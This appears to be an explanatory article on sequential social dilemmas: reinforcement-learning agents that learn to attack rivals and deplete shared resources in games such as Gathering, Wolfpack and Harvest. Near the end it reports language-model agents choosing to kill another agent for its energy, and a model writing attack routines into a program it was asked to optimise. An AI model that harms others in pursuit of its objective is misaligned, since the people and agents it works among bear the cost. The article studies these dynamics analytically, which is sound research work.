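# Sequential social dilemmas and emergent conflict among reinforcement learning agents

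## Social dilemmas, learning agents and what it means to predict an outcome

A sequential social dilemma is a game, played over many time steps, in which each player has a reason to act selfishly although all of them would do better if nobody did. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term to study what happens when several artificial agents learn by trial and error in one environment, each rewarded only for its own success. Agents in such experiments have learned to attack rivals, exhaust a shared resource and leave necessary work to others, though nobody programmed them to. The subject draws on reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, and on game theory, which developed mostly in economics. Readers need a little of both to ask precisely whether anyone could have predicted the behaviour.

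### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, using the consequences of its actions instead of examples of correct ones. At each time step, the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, and training changes this rule to increase the total reward.

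The sum of an agent's rewards over an episode, meaning one complete play of the game, is its return. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the default in the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, a reward 25 steps away keeps 78 per cent of its weight. With a γ of 0.9, it keeps only 7 per cent, so the agent has little reason to make an effort now for a later reward, whether by sparing a resource or getting rid of a competitor. The agent is trained to maximise its own expected return, where "expected" is needed because chance makes the return vary from one episode to the next. The reward rule and the discount factor completely determine this objective.

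One common method, Q-learning, works through estimates. For each situation s and action a the agent keeps a number Q(s, a), its current guess at the return it will get by taking that action and then acting as well as it knows how. After every step it corrects the guess:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the new situation, and the "max" term is the agent's estimate for the best action available there. The learning rate α sets how far each correction goes. Suppose the old estimate was 2, the reward was 1, the best next estimate is 3, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, which is 1.7 above the old estimate, so the estimate moves a tenth of that distance, to 2.17.

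Value therefore spreads backwards through a chain of actions, from the one that earned the reward to those that made it possible. This is how the agent does credit assignment, or working out which earlier action caused a later reward. The process is slow and error-prone when the delay is long. The agent must also keep trying actions that look worse, or it would never find out that one of them is better. A simple method is to act at random some fraction of the time and reduce that fraction during training.

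A game played on a screen has far too many situations for a table of Q-values, so a neural network computes the estimates instead. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when it turned out better than expected. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used one of these algorithms in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Both kinds of algorithm have the same objective.

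### Several learners in one environment

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning has only one agent. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called this view solipsistic because any other agent can appear only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman proposed using the Markov game instead, in which several agents act at once in an environment with changing states and each receives its own reward. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* points out that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had already introduced this model in 1953 under the name "stochastic game", which game theorists still prefer.

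A Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule and a reward rule for each player. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given only the current state and all the players' actions. Player i's reward, rᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N), depends on the state and on every player's action. In the gridworld games of 2017 and later, where agents move on a grid of squares, each agent sees only the part of the state near it.

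Other agents can thus affect an agent in two ways, through its reward at the current step and through the state it faces at the next. The second is easy to overlook. If an agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it picks, its reward rule does not include other agents, but a neighbour that reaches the tree first still changes how much reward it will receive.

The simplest way to train agents in such a game is independent learning, in which each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own experience. Under the definition in *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), each agent treats the others as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) explains that an agent's best policy is a best response to the others' policies, so it changes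 when they do. If the others stopped learning, single-agent methods would again be adequate.

When several agents learn at once, the mathematical guarantees that a learning algorithm will converge no longer hold. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a review of the theory, reports that independent learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings but often do well enough in practice. Leibo and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to describe what a given learning rule leads to, rather than prescribe a good one. They regarded an environment that changes because other agents are learning as "a feature, not a bug". Their agents do not reason about one another's learning, which is a strong restriction.

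### Greed, fear and equilibrium

In a social dilemma each agent is tempted or afraid into a choice that leaves all worse off than if all had cooperated. Game theory usually studies it in a two-by-two table. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, once, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward; if both defect, each gets P, the punishment. When one defects on a cooperator, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator S, the sucker's payoff. The table is a social dilemma when

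- R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being the one who gets exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns at exploiting each other;
- and either T > R, which is greed, or P > S, which is fear, or both.

Players defect out of greed, to gain from a cooperator, or out of fear, to avoid being exploited by a defector. The three classic games differ in which of these motives are present. The numbers here are those used by Leibo and colleagues.

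| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) | Equilibria without chance moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes | both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no | one defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes | both cooperate, or both defect |

The last column lists Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. In symbols, if uᵢ is player i's expected payoff, σᵢ* its policy and σ₋ᵢ* the policies of everybody else, then

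uᵢ(σᵢ*, σ₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every alternative sᵢ.

A player's regret is the most it could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs, so every player has zero regret in an exact equilibrium. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) gives both definitions in full. An equilibrium need not be good for any player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1. Both would get 3 if they cooperated, but neither can bring about that outcome alone. Chicken and Stag Hunt each have a further equilibrium, in which each player chooses between its two actions with equal probability.

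### A public goods game with five players

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players, but the arithmetic can stay simple. In one example, five players each have one coin, which they can keep or put into a common pot. The bank triples the pot and divides it equally among all five players, whether or not they contributed.

Each coin put in the pot becomes three, which are split equally among the five players. A contributor therefore gives up 1 coin and gets 0.6 back from it, a loss of 0.4 whatever the others do. Each player ends with 3 coins if all five contribute and 1 if nobody does. A lone contributor ends with 0.6, and a lone free-rider among four contributors ends with 1 + 2.4 = 3.4.

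| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a player who contributes | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Payoff to a player who keeps the coin | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, drew payoff tables like this one as what is now called a Schelling diagram. The diagram plots one player's payoff against the number of others who cooperate, with one curve for cooperating and one for defecting. In the coin game, both curves are straight lines that rise to the right, because everyone gains from other people's contributions. The line for keeping the coin rises from 1.0 to 3.4, and the line for contributing is always 0.4 lower, rising from 0.6 to 3.0. Keeping the coin is therefore always better for the individual, and the only Nash equilibrium is at the far left, where nobody contributes.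 Each player gets 1.0 there (the left end of the upper line), but would get 3.0 if everyone contributed (the right end of the lower line).

Schelling also asked how many people must cooperate before they gain from it, even if everyone else free-rides. Here the minimum is two, because two contributors get 1.2 each, more than the 1 they would get if nobody contributed, while the other three get 2.2 each. This minimum varies a good deal between real cases. Schelling observed that if enough whalers hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers will be better off for their restraint.

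Hughes and colleagues applied the concepts of greed and fear to these curves. Fear means that the defectors' curve is higher at the left, where few others cooperate, and greed means that it is higher at the right, where many do. The coin game has both, like the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the defectors' curve were higher only at the left, the curves would cross and the game would resemble a Stag Hunt, in which cooperation holds once enough people join. Schemes for repairing a dilemma work by moving the curves. In reward exchange, for example, each agent keeps a fixed share of its reward and the others divide the rest.

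The coin game is a public goods dilemma, in which players are tempted to leave to others the work that benefits everyone but burdens whoever does it. In a commons dilemma, players are tempted to take too much of a shared resource. The incentives in the two can be formally identical, but they may differ for a learner, since cooperation requires acting in a public goods dilemma and holding back in a commons dilemma.

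### What people expected before 2017

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that self-interested members of a large group will not contribute to a common benefit unless somebody compels them or offers a separate private reward. Garrett Hardin's essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) described herders sharing an open pasture. Each herder keeps the whole gain from one more animal but bears only a share of the damage, so all of them add animals until the pasture fails. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) give the general form of the argument, which is that people keep taking as long as their gain from one more unit exceeds their own share of the added harm. One person who foresees the problem cannot solve it by holding back alone.

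Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) collected cases of fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. A fair number of the communities that used them had kept them going for generations without a private owner or a state in charge. These cases refute Hardin's forecast, but they don't change the payoff inequalities that define a social dilemma. Ostrom's villagers could talk, watch one another, fine offenders and rewrite their own rules, none of which is possible in the coin game. Much of the disagreement between Hardin and Ostrom is about which rules people were actually playing under.

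Laboratory experiments became somewhat more like conditions in the field. Perolat and colleagues recount that in a video-game version of a commons that Marco Janssen and Ostrom ran in 2008, participants often solved the problem by dividing the resource into territories. But an environment with space and time is too complicated for the standard tools of game theory, so researchers had no game-theoretic prediction to compare with such a result.

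Computer scientists and sociologists had meanwhile been studying learning agents, mostly in two-by-two games. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites trained reinforcement learners on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 1996. In *Learning dynamics in social dilemmas*, Macy and Flache (2002) justified such work on the grounds that the Nash equilibrium cannot precisely predict the outcome of repeated games with mixed motives, or how a population moves from one equilibrium to another. By 2017 researchers had identified many mechanisms that can stabilize cooperation in these games, including reciprocity, norm enforcement and the pattern of which players interact.

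In nearly all of this work, cooperating was a single move, and the learner only had to learn whether to choose C or D. In a fishery, restraint is a pattern of behaviour over a season. It comes in degrees, and a newcomer has to learn how to practise it as well as whether to. Leibo and colleagues' main criticism of matrix games was that they leave this out. When agents choose between whole policies, it can matter that one is harder to learn than the other, and no change to the payoffs R, P, S and T can represent that difference.

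### Estimating a game from play

If cooperation and defection are policies carried out over thousands of steps, nobody can write down the four payoffs directly. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, researchers estimate them by playing trained policies against one another. These estimates become the payoffs of a simpler game in which choosing a policy is one move.

To estimate the payoffs in a two-player game, researchers start with one set of policies that behave cooperatively and another set that do not. They draw a policy for each player, run a full episode, and record what each player earned. They repeat this for all four pairings until the averages stabilize. The averages are estimates of R, S, T and P, which can then be checked against the inequalities. Leibo and colleagues define a Markov game as a sequential social dilemma when at least one such payoff table, estimated from the game's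 own policies, satisfies the inequalities. For five players and two kinds of policy, a full table would need 32 cells with five payoffs each, whereas a Schelling diagram needs ten averages, which is why later studies switched to the diagram.

Wellman and colleagues trace the method to work around 2001 on bidding in supply chains and on pricing games with up to twenty agents. In one early success, analysis of the estimated game helped explain why the 2003 tournament of trading programs, written separately by different teams, kept collapsing into ruinous price-cutting.

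The survey describes weaknesses in the estimated game. The payoffs are averages of noisy runs. More seriously, the game contains only the policies that somebody thought to include, so an equilibrium between two of them may not hold when a third is added. Another problem for prediction is that the policies usually come from training, so the payoff table exists only after the agents have learned. It can show what kind of game they were in and which policy would earn a higher payoff from then on, but it is poor evidence that anybody could have known this from the rules.

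### Three grounds for a prediction

What, then, would it take to have seen an outcome coming? It may be foreseeable

- (a) from one agent's training objective alone;
- (b) from that objective together with the rules of the environment and the number and aims of the other agents;
- (c) only by running the training.

That an agent with a reward for apples will learn to walk towards apples is a prediction of type (a). That nobody contributes in the coin game is one of type (b). It takes the tripling, the five-way split and the knowledge that the other four are out for themselves, and with those in hand it takes no simulation. (Training would still need some patience. While the other four choose at random, their choices alone make a player's payoff vary with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the learner has to pick out a difference of 0.4 against that.)

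It is easy to confuse (a) and (b) because in a Markov game an agent's reward can depend on what others do. In the coin game, you can't work out from the objective "maximise your own coins" whether an agent will contribute. You can work it out from the payoff formula, 1 minus your contribution plus 0.6 times everybody's contributions, but that formula also includes the rules of the game and the other four players' contributions. The fair convention is to count under (a) only what the agent earns reward for and how steeply it discounts delay. Anything about how the world responds or how others behave belongs to (b), even if a programmer has written it into the reward function. A useful check is to keep the objective the same and change which other agents are present. If the agent behaves differently with eleven neighbours than it does alone, the objective alone did not determine its behaviour.

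The three small games illustrate the difference between (b) and (c). Suppose two learners have no memory of earlier rounds and both start by choosing at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating against either move, so mutual defection is a safe forecast. In the Stag Hunt, with the payoffs in the table, cooperating and defecting both give an average payoff of 2 against a random partner, so early luck can tip the learners into either equilibrium. The rules narrow the outcome to those equilibria, but which one the learners reach depends on the run. In Chicken, the rules point towards one defector and one cooperator, but they can't determine which learner will be which because the two are identical.

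These verdicts depend on the details of the game. If the payoff for mutual cooperation in the Stag Hunt rises from 4 to 10, cooperating with a random partner earns 5 on average, compared with 2 for defecting, so the forecast moves back to (b). If players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have a memory, a policy can answer defection with defection, which adds equilibria and may make cooperation stable. The verdicts also depend on how specific the question is. The rules may be enough to show that agents will fight, but not how much or how early in training.

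Some outcomes surely fall under (c) only because nobody has thought hard enough about them, but there are mathematical reasons to think that this is not true of all of them. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) considers deterministic ways of adjusting play that leave players at rest once they are in a Nash equilibrium. It proves that in some games, under any such method, there are starting points from which the players never reach the set of equilibria. The main example is a special game with a continuous ring of equilibria, and the theorem does not cover learning with randomness in it, which includes nearly all reinforcement learning. The paper cites an older result by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that is closer to the case of independent learners. It shows that when players know only their own payoffs, their learning can miss the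 equilibrium even if there is only one. So even a complete list of equilibria does not guarantee a correct prediction of where training will go. Hindsight can lead to the opposite error, because almost any result looks obvious from the rules once somebody has seen it. An outcome belongs under (b) only if the reasoning rules out the other outcomes that the same rules would have allowed.

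## Gathering and Wolfpack, 2017: how scarcity produced aggression

Leibo and colleagues tested their idea of a sequential social dilemma on two small video games. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out of the game. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are close by when one of them catches it. The researchers changed the supply of apples, the length of a knockout and the bonus for hunting together, and measured how much the agents learned to attack or hunt alone.

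### The exact definition

A sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game, a set of policies Π_C that count as cooperation and a set Π_D that count as defection, with no policy in both sets. Let π_C and π_D be one policy from each set. Let V(π, π′) be a player's expected return, from a given starting state, when it follows π and the other player follows π′. The four payoffs are then

- R = V(π_C, π_C)
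- S = V(π_C, π_D)
- T = V(π_D, π_C)
- P = V(π_D, π_D)

The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, these payoffs satisfy the inequalities for a social dilemma.

Learned policies vary in how cooperative they are, so Leibo and colleagues classify them by measuring a behaviour, such as how often a policy attacks, and setting two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. Whether a game meets the definition therefore depends partly on the choice of measure and thresholds. The definition also does not determine whether agents trained in the game will learn either kind of policy.

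### The rules and the learners

In Gathering, a player receives a reward of 1 for picking an apple, which then disappears and grows back after a fixed number of steps. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits tag the other player, removing it from the game for a fixed time. Neither player receives a reward or penalty for tagging, so an attacker can gain only a period without competition for the apples.

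In Wolfpack, a capture happens when either wolf touches the prey. Each wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, then receives a reward, which is larger if both wolves are there. A wolf outside the radius receives nothing. In the game's story, the reward is larger because two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one.

An episode of either game lasts 1,000 steps. A player has eight actions: four moves, two turns, firing the beam and standing still. It sees a coloured image of the squares up to 15 ahead and 10 to each side.

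Each agent learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values from this image. The default network was small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. The agent stored its latest 100,000 steps of experience, about 100 episodes, in a replay buffer and trained on random samples from it. At first all its actions were random, and the random share fell steadily to a tenth. Its policy depended only on the current image, so it could respond to the other player's earlier actions only if their results were still in view.

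Leibo and colleagues measured aggression in Gathering by dividing the number of shots an agent fired by the time that both players were in the game. This count includes missed and accidental shots. When a tenth of actions are chosen at random from eight options, about one action in 80 is a random shot. For Wolfpack, they used 2 minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, which equals the share of captures made by a lone wolf. If both wolves are present at 70 captures out of 100, the average is 1.7 and the measure is 0.3.

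### Scarce apples and long removals

After 40 million training steps (40,000 episodes), the agents fired most where apples grew back slowly and a tagged player stayed out for a long time. They fired less where apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When an agent's firing rate did change with further learning, it almost always rose.

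In Wolfpack, the wolves made more captures together when the bonus was higher or the capture radius was wider. They learned to do this in two ways. Sometimes they met first and then hunted the prey together, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited beside it for the other.

A simple calculation with invented figures can show why both the supply of apples and the removal time matter in Gathering. Suppose that apples arrive at a rate of 0.2 a step and two players share them equally, getting 0.1 each. One player spends 10 steps aiming, during which it collects nothing, and then has all the apples to itself for the 25 steps that its rival is away. It loses 0.1 apples a step while aiming and gains an extra 0.1 a step afterwards. Without discounting it would come out 1.5 apples ahead, but the gain arrives later than the cost and so counts for less:

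net gain = 0.1 × (γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + … + γ³⁴) − 0.1 × (1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

The attack yields a net gain of about 1.05 discounted apples with γ = 0.99 (2.01 − 0.96), but a net loss of about 0.33 with γ = 0.9 (0.32 − 0.65). It breaks even at a discount factor of roughly 0.945. Repeating the attack each time the rival returns makes the total gain or loss larger without changing its sign.

With γ = 0.99, the rival must be removed for at least 12 steps to make up for the 10 steps spent aiming, but with γ = 0.9, even permanent removal would not be enough.

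To include plentiful apples, suppose also that a player can pick no more than 0.3 apples a step, however many there are.

| Apples arriving per step | Each player's share with a rival | A player's share alone | Net gain from tagging, γ = 0.99 | Net gain from tagging, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +1.05 | −0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.10 | −0.98 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −2.87 | −1.95 |

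In the bottom row, each player already collects as fast as it can, so removing the rival gains nothing and aiming wastes time. Leibo and colleagues found that very abundant apples prevented aggression at every discount factor they tried, and they give the same explanation. They also found more tagging among agents with higher discount factors, which is consistent with the calculation.

The calculation matches the experiment less well when apples are very scarce. If only 0.1 apples arrive per step, all the figures in the top row halve, so the attacker gains less from an attack. In the experiment, however, aggression kept rising as apples became scarcer. One likely reason is that the invented example counts every step of aiming as a loss to the attacker. In the real game, a player that has run out of apples to pick loses very little by aiming while it waits for them to grow back.

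### The payoff tables behind the games

Leibo and colleagues estimated each environment's payoff table from play to find out what kind of dilemma it contained. For Gathering, they used agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and agents trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They then matched these agents against each other in every environment.

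Some environments were not social dilemmas, but most of those that were had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The greed comes from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. The fear arises because a player facing an aggressive rival earns less by staying peaceful than by being aggressive too. Two aggressive players take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets.

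Wolfpack produced all three classic games (Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt), depending on the bonus and the capture radius. Gathering can also reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a researcher who knew only the payoff tables would have treated those versions of the two games as the same problem.

### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also changed the learners themselves, with these results:

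| Change to both learners | Firing in Gathering | Lone captures in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | more | more |
| Larger replay buffer | less | less |
| Larger neural network | more | less |

The effect of the discount factor in Gathering fits the break-even calculation, because an agent that tags gives up reward now to get more later. But similar reasoning makes the wrong prediction for Wolfpack. Suppose a wolf has cornered the prey and would get twice the reward if its partner were there. Waiting d steps is worthwhile when 2γᵈ is greater than 1, which means up to 68 steps with γ = 0.99 but only 6 with γ = 0.9. More patient wolves should therefore wait longer and hunt together more often, but in the experiment they hunted alone more often. Leibo and colleagues explain the effect of the discount factor only for Gathering.

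Patience makes learning agents less cooperative in some games and more cooperative in others. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, placed 2,500 learners on a grid and had them play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Lower discount factors reduced cooperation, which almost vanished at 0.7 or below. Each player could see how many of its neighbours were cooperating, so cooperating now could bring more cooperation from them later, whereas in Gathering the delayed benefit comes from attacking.

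The larger replay buffer held a million steps instead of 100,000. Leibo and colleagues explain its effect by the extra experience it gives an agent of the other player's behaviour. They suggest that this helps more with dodging than with aiming in Gathering, and helps the wolves coordinate in Wolfpack. The explanation is plausible, but a larger buffer also keeps older experience, so the agent keeps training against behaviour the other player may have abandoned.

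Network size had opposite effects in the two games. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) report in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for DeepMind's website, that agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering at every level of scarcity but cooperated more in Wolfpack.

Larger networks led to more defection in Gathering but more cooperation in Wolfpack because they made the harder skill in each game easier to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other player, but to tag that player it must track a moving target, line up with it and hit it twice. In Wolfpack, a wolf can chase the prey without regard to its partner, but to hunt as a pair it must adjust to where the partner is.

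Leibo and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and another is easy to imagine. A larger network might have made agents better at dodging, for example, and so made tagging less worthwhile. They explained the effect of the larger replay buffer in the same way. A direct test would make aiming easier, leave everything else the same, and check whether the gap between small and large networks closed.

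Later work also suggests that the Gathering result is not a general rule about capable agents. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained 900 players that shared one network in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Larger networks and larger replay buffers both increased cooperation, as long as the players explored little. Defecting in this game takes no skill, since it is a single move. The buffer result agrees with that of Leibo and colleagues, while the network result is closer to Wolfpack than to Gathering.

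Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found a looser parallel among seven small language models competing for a limited number of places. When there were places for fewer than about half of the agents, populations with diverse models and some ability to adapt overloaded the resource more often than coin-flipping agents did, and less often when there were more places. The comparison under scarcity is somewhat unfair, though, because Johnson set the coin's odds to match the number of places, a number the other agents did not know.

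### Why a payoff table cannot show the difference

Larger networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. If both games are modelled as the same Prisoner's Dilemma, a theory that predicts behaviour from the four payoffs alone can't account for this difference, because it must make the same prediction for both games. Such a model also assumes that agents can carry out either move perfectly from the start, so it leaves out the need to learn how.

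Subtracting a penalty from the payoff of whichever move is harder to learn would not fix the table, because a payoff recurs every time the agents play, whereas the difficulty of learning to aim matters only until the agent has learned it. Researchers estimate the table after the defectors have learned to aim, so it shows what the learned policies earn but not how the difficulty of learning affects which policies agents reach.

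The two games had the same type of payoff table, but not the same numbers. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) came closer to a controlled comparison in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*. They trained pairs of agents in eight versions of a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. In every version, two agents on the stag's square got 25 each, an agent alone with the stag lost 1, and an agent that reached a plant got 2. The versions differed only in whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places, and whether the stag moved towards the nearest agent or at random.

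In five versions the agents mostly learned to hunt together. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they almost always gathered plants instead, even though hunting earns an average of 12 against a partner equally likely to do either, and gathering earns 2. Yasir and colleagues then trained new agents in those three versions, with plants worth nothing at first. These agents learned to hunt and continued to do so much of the time after plants regained their value, so cooperation was possible in those versions even though agents starting from scratch did not learn it.

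*Investigating Relational State Abstraction in Collaborative MARL* (2024) uses a later version of Wolfpack that removes the choice between hunting alone and hunting together. Three predators pursue two prey, and they still have to learn to coordinate because a capture needs at least two predators on neighbouring squares.

### Is it aggression?

The agents' shooting attracted much attention in February 2017, which some commentators thought was undeserved. In *Artificial intelligence*, a commentary for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Loukides (2017) argued that the experiment showed nothing and advised readers not to give their AIs guns. The designers had put a weapon in the game and trained agents to score as highly as possible, so he found it unsurprising that the agents used the weapon when it helped.

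Leibo and colleagues' reply follows from the descriptive purpose of their work. The supply of apples and how long a hit agent was removed from the game can explain why agents fired often in some versions of Gathering and much less in others. The beam's presence can't explain this difference because it was available in every version. Loukides expected a computer to shoot only as part of an efficient strategy, which is close to what the experiment found.

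The objection extends beyond the beam, because the designers also attached no penalty to tagging and gave the players no way to agree on how to divide the apples. We therefore cannot infer from the experiment how often agents would fight if they had other ways to deal with scarcity. Removing the beam does not always help, either. When Perolat and colleagues took the beam out of their commons game, the agents used the shared resource less sustainably.

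In these experiments, "aggression" means a high rate of firing. "Greed" and "fear" are likewise labels for two inequalities, and renaming them would not change any result. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing inside them that directly corresponds to trust or concern for others, and they claim to model only the part of cooperation that comes from habit. They would presumably accept that the shooting is ordinary reward-seeking. The objection that "aggression" suggests an angry machine is fair, but it does not weaken the finding that competition for scarce apples made shooting worth learning.

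### Language models and the same temptation

Wording matters more when the player is a language model, because the words are part of its input. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put two language model agents next to each other with little energy and no food. Each could share energy with the other, or kill it and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt called the situation a game. These percentages would fit five out of six trials and one out of six, so there may have been too few trials to know the size of the effect. Five of the eight models tested never attacked under either prompt.

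*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) returned to Gathering with ten players and about 120 places where apples grow. A language model wrote a program that all ten players ran, then revised it three times after seeing the results, so the players did not learn by trial and error. The model was instructed to maximise the average reward per player.

Under these rules, shooting should not help, because a player that removes another gains apples at the expense of a copy of itself, and both lose time they could have spent collecting. But when the language model was given only the average reward, it wrote a program with a detailed combat routine, in which players chased wounded opponents up to eight squares away and fired first at any opponent that came within two squares. When it was also given scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, it wrote a program that never fired and divided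 the map into territories.

The average reward gave the model little reason to remove the combat routines. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the programmer, the ten players together collected 4.58 apples a step when the model received only the reward and 4.59 when it also received the other scores. Gallego's published programs are examples from particular runs, so it is unclear how often the combat routines appeared. The prompt may also have encouraged them, since it included the phrase "temporarily removes rivals" to describe the beam and a ready-made function called "exploitative_action". Gallego's result is therefore weak evidence about incentives, but it shows that a language model can write an attack into its program when the objective gives no reason for one.

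### Which results could anyone have predicted?

Agents in Gathering were trained to collect apples, with later ones counting for slightly less. This objective stayed the same when the researchers changed how fast apples grew back, but the agents tagged each other often when apples were scarce and much less when they were plentiful. One agent's objective would therefore not have been enough to predict the tagging, which also depended on the supply of apples and the presence of another agent.

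The main result belongs under (b), since the rules and the presence of a second self-interested player are enough to predict it. Tagging benefits a patient agent when apples are scarce and removals are long. Lasting peace is unlikely in those conditions, because a peaceful rival is worth removing and a player that never fires at an aggressive one gets no time alone with the apples. These agents also could not keep the peace by punishing past attacks, since they could respond only to what was currently in view. The effects of the bonus and the capture radius in Wolfpack also belong under (b), because raising either one makes hunting together more rewarding or easier.

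Other results belong under (c). The rules were not enough to predict exactly when tagging becomes worthwhile, because that depends on how quickly a trained agent can aim. They allow wolves either to meet before the hunt or to wait beside the prey, and the natural forecast about patient wolves was wrong. The effect of network size also belongs here, at least as of 2017. The rules were consistent with a larger network helping agents dodge even more than it helped them aim, though someone might have guessed that aiming and pack hunting were the harder skills.

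## The commons game, 2017: depletion, then recovery through conflict

In Gathering, an apple always grew back after a fixed number of steps, so the players could never use up the supply. Perolat and colleagues removed that guarantee in the commons game, later called Harvest. Apples there grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch picked bare stays bare until the next episode. As twelve agents learned the game, they first depleted the apples, then restored the supply by knocking one another out of play.

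### How apples grow back

An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. At every step, a new apple grows in an empty spot with probability p, which depends on how many apples are within two squares of that spot. If that number stays the same, a new apple takes 1/p steps to appear on average.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
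| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| more than 4 | 0.1 | 10 steps |

Picking an apple therefore leaves one fewer for later harvests and can also slow the growth of new ones. In a plus-shaped patch of five spots, every spot is within two squares of all the others, so the number of apples left in the patch determines the chance that a new one grows in each empty spot.

| Apples left in the patch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
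|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New apples per step, on average | 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |

With three apples left, for example, two spots are empty, and each has a 0.05 chance of growing an apple at each step. Leaving three apples gives the best lasting supply, with one new apple every ten steps on average. Apples can't grow in a full patch because there is no room, and a patch that has been emptied never recovers.

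*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of games for testing learning agents, includes a harsher version of the regrowth rule. A spot with one apple nearby takes 1,000 steps on average to grow another, and even a spot with three or more nearby takes 40.

Agents can also fire a "time-out beam" five squares wide, which removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. One hit is enough, whereas Gathering required two. Tagging again brings no reward or penalty, so it costs the shooter only the time it could have spent picking apples. In the human experiments that inspired the game, participants could instead pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues considered the beam more realistic because it has its effect within the game and not just on the scores. (Hughes and colleagues later used a version of Harvest with fines.)

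The learners were deep Q-networks like those in Gathering, again with a discount factor of 0.99. They could not send messages or make agreements.

### One agent alone

Perolat and colleagues first tested whether a single agent could learn to manage the apples. They used a small map on which an agent acting at random sometimes picks every apple. The agent's return rose steadily with training, and it came close to learning the best possible route, which harvests the apples without exhausting them. A Q-learning agent can thus learn restraint when it gets all the benefit itself.

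The experiments with twelve agents mostly used a larger map, which several agents could easily deplete but one could not. The comparison with the single-agent control therefore changes the map as well as the number of agents. If anything, the smaller map makes the control more convincing, because a lone agent could have depleted it.

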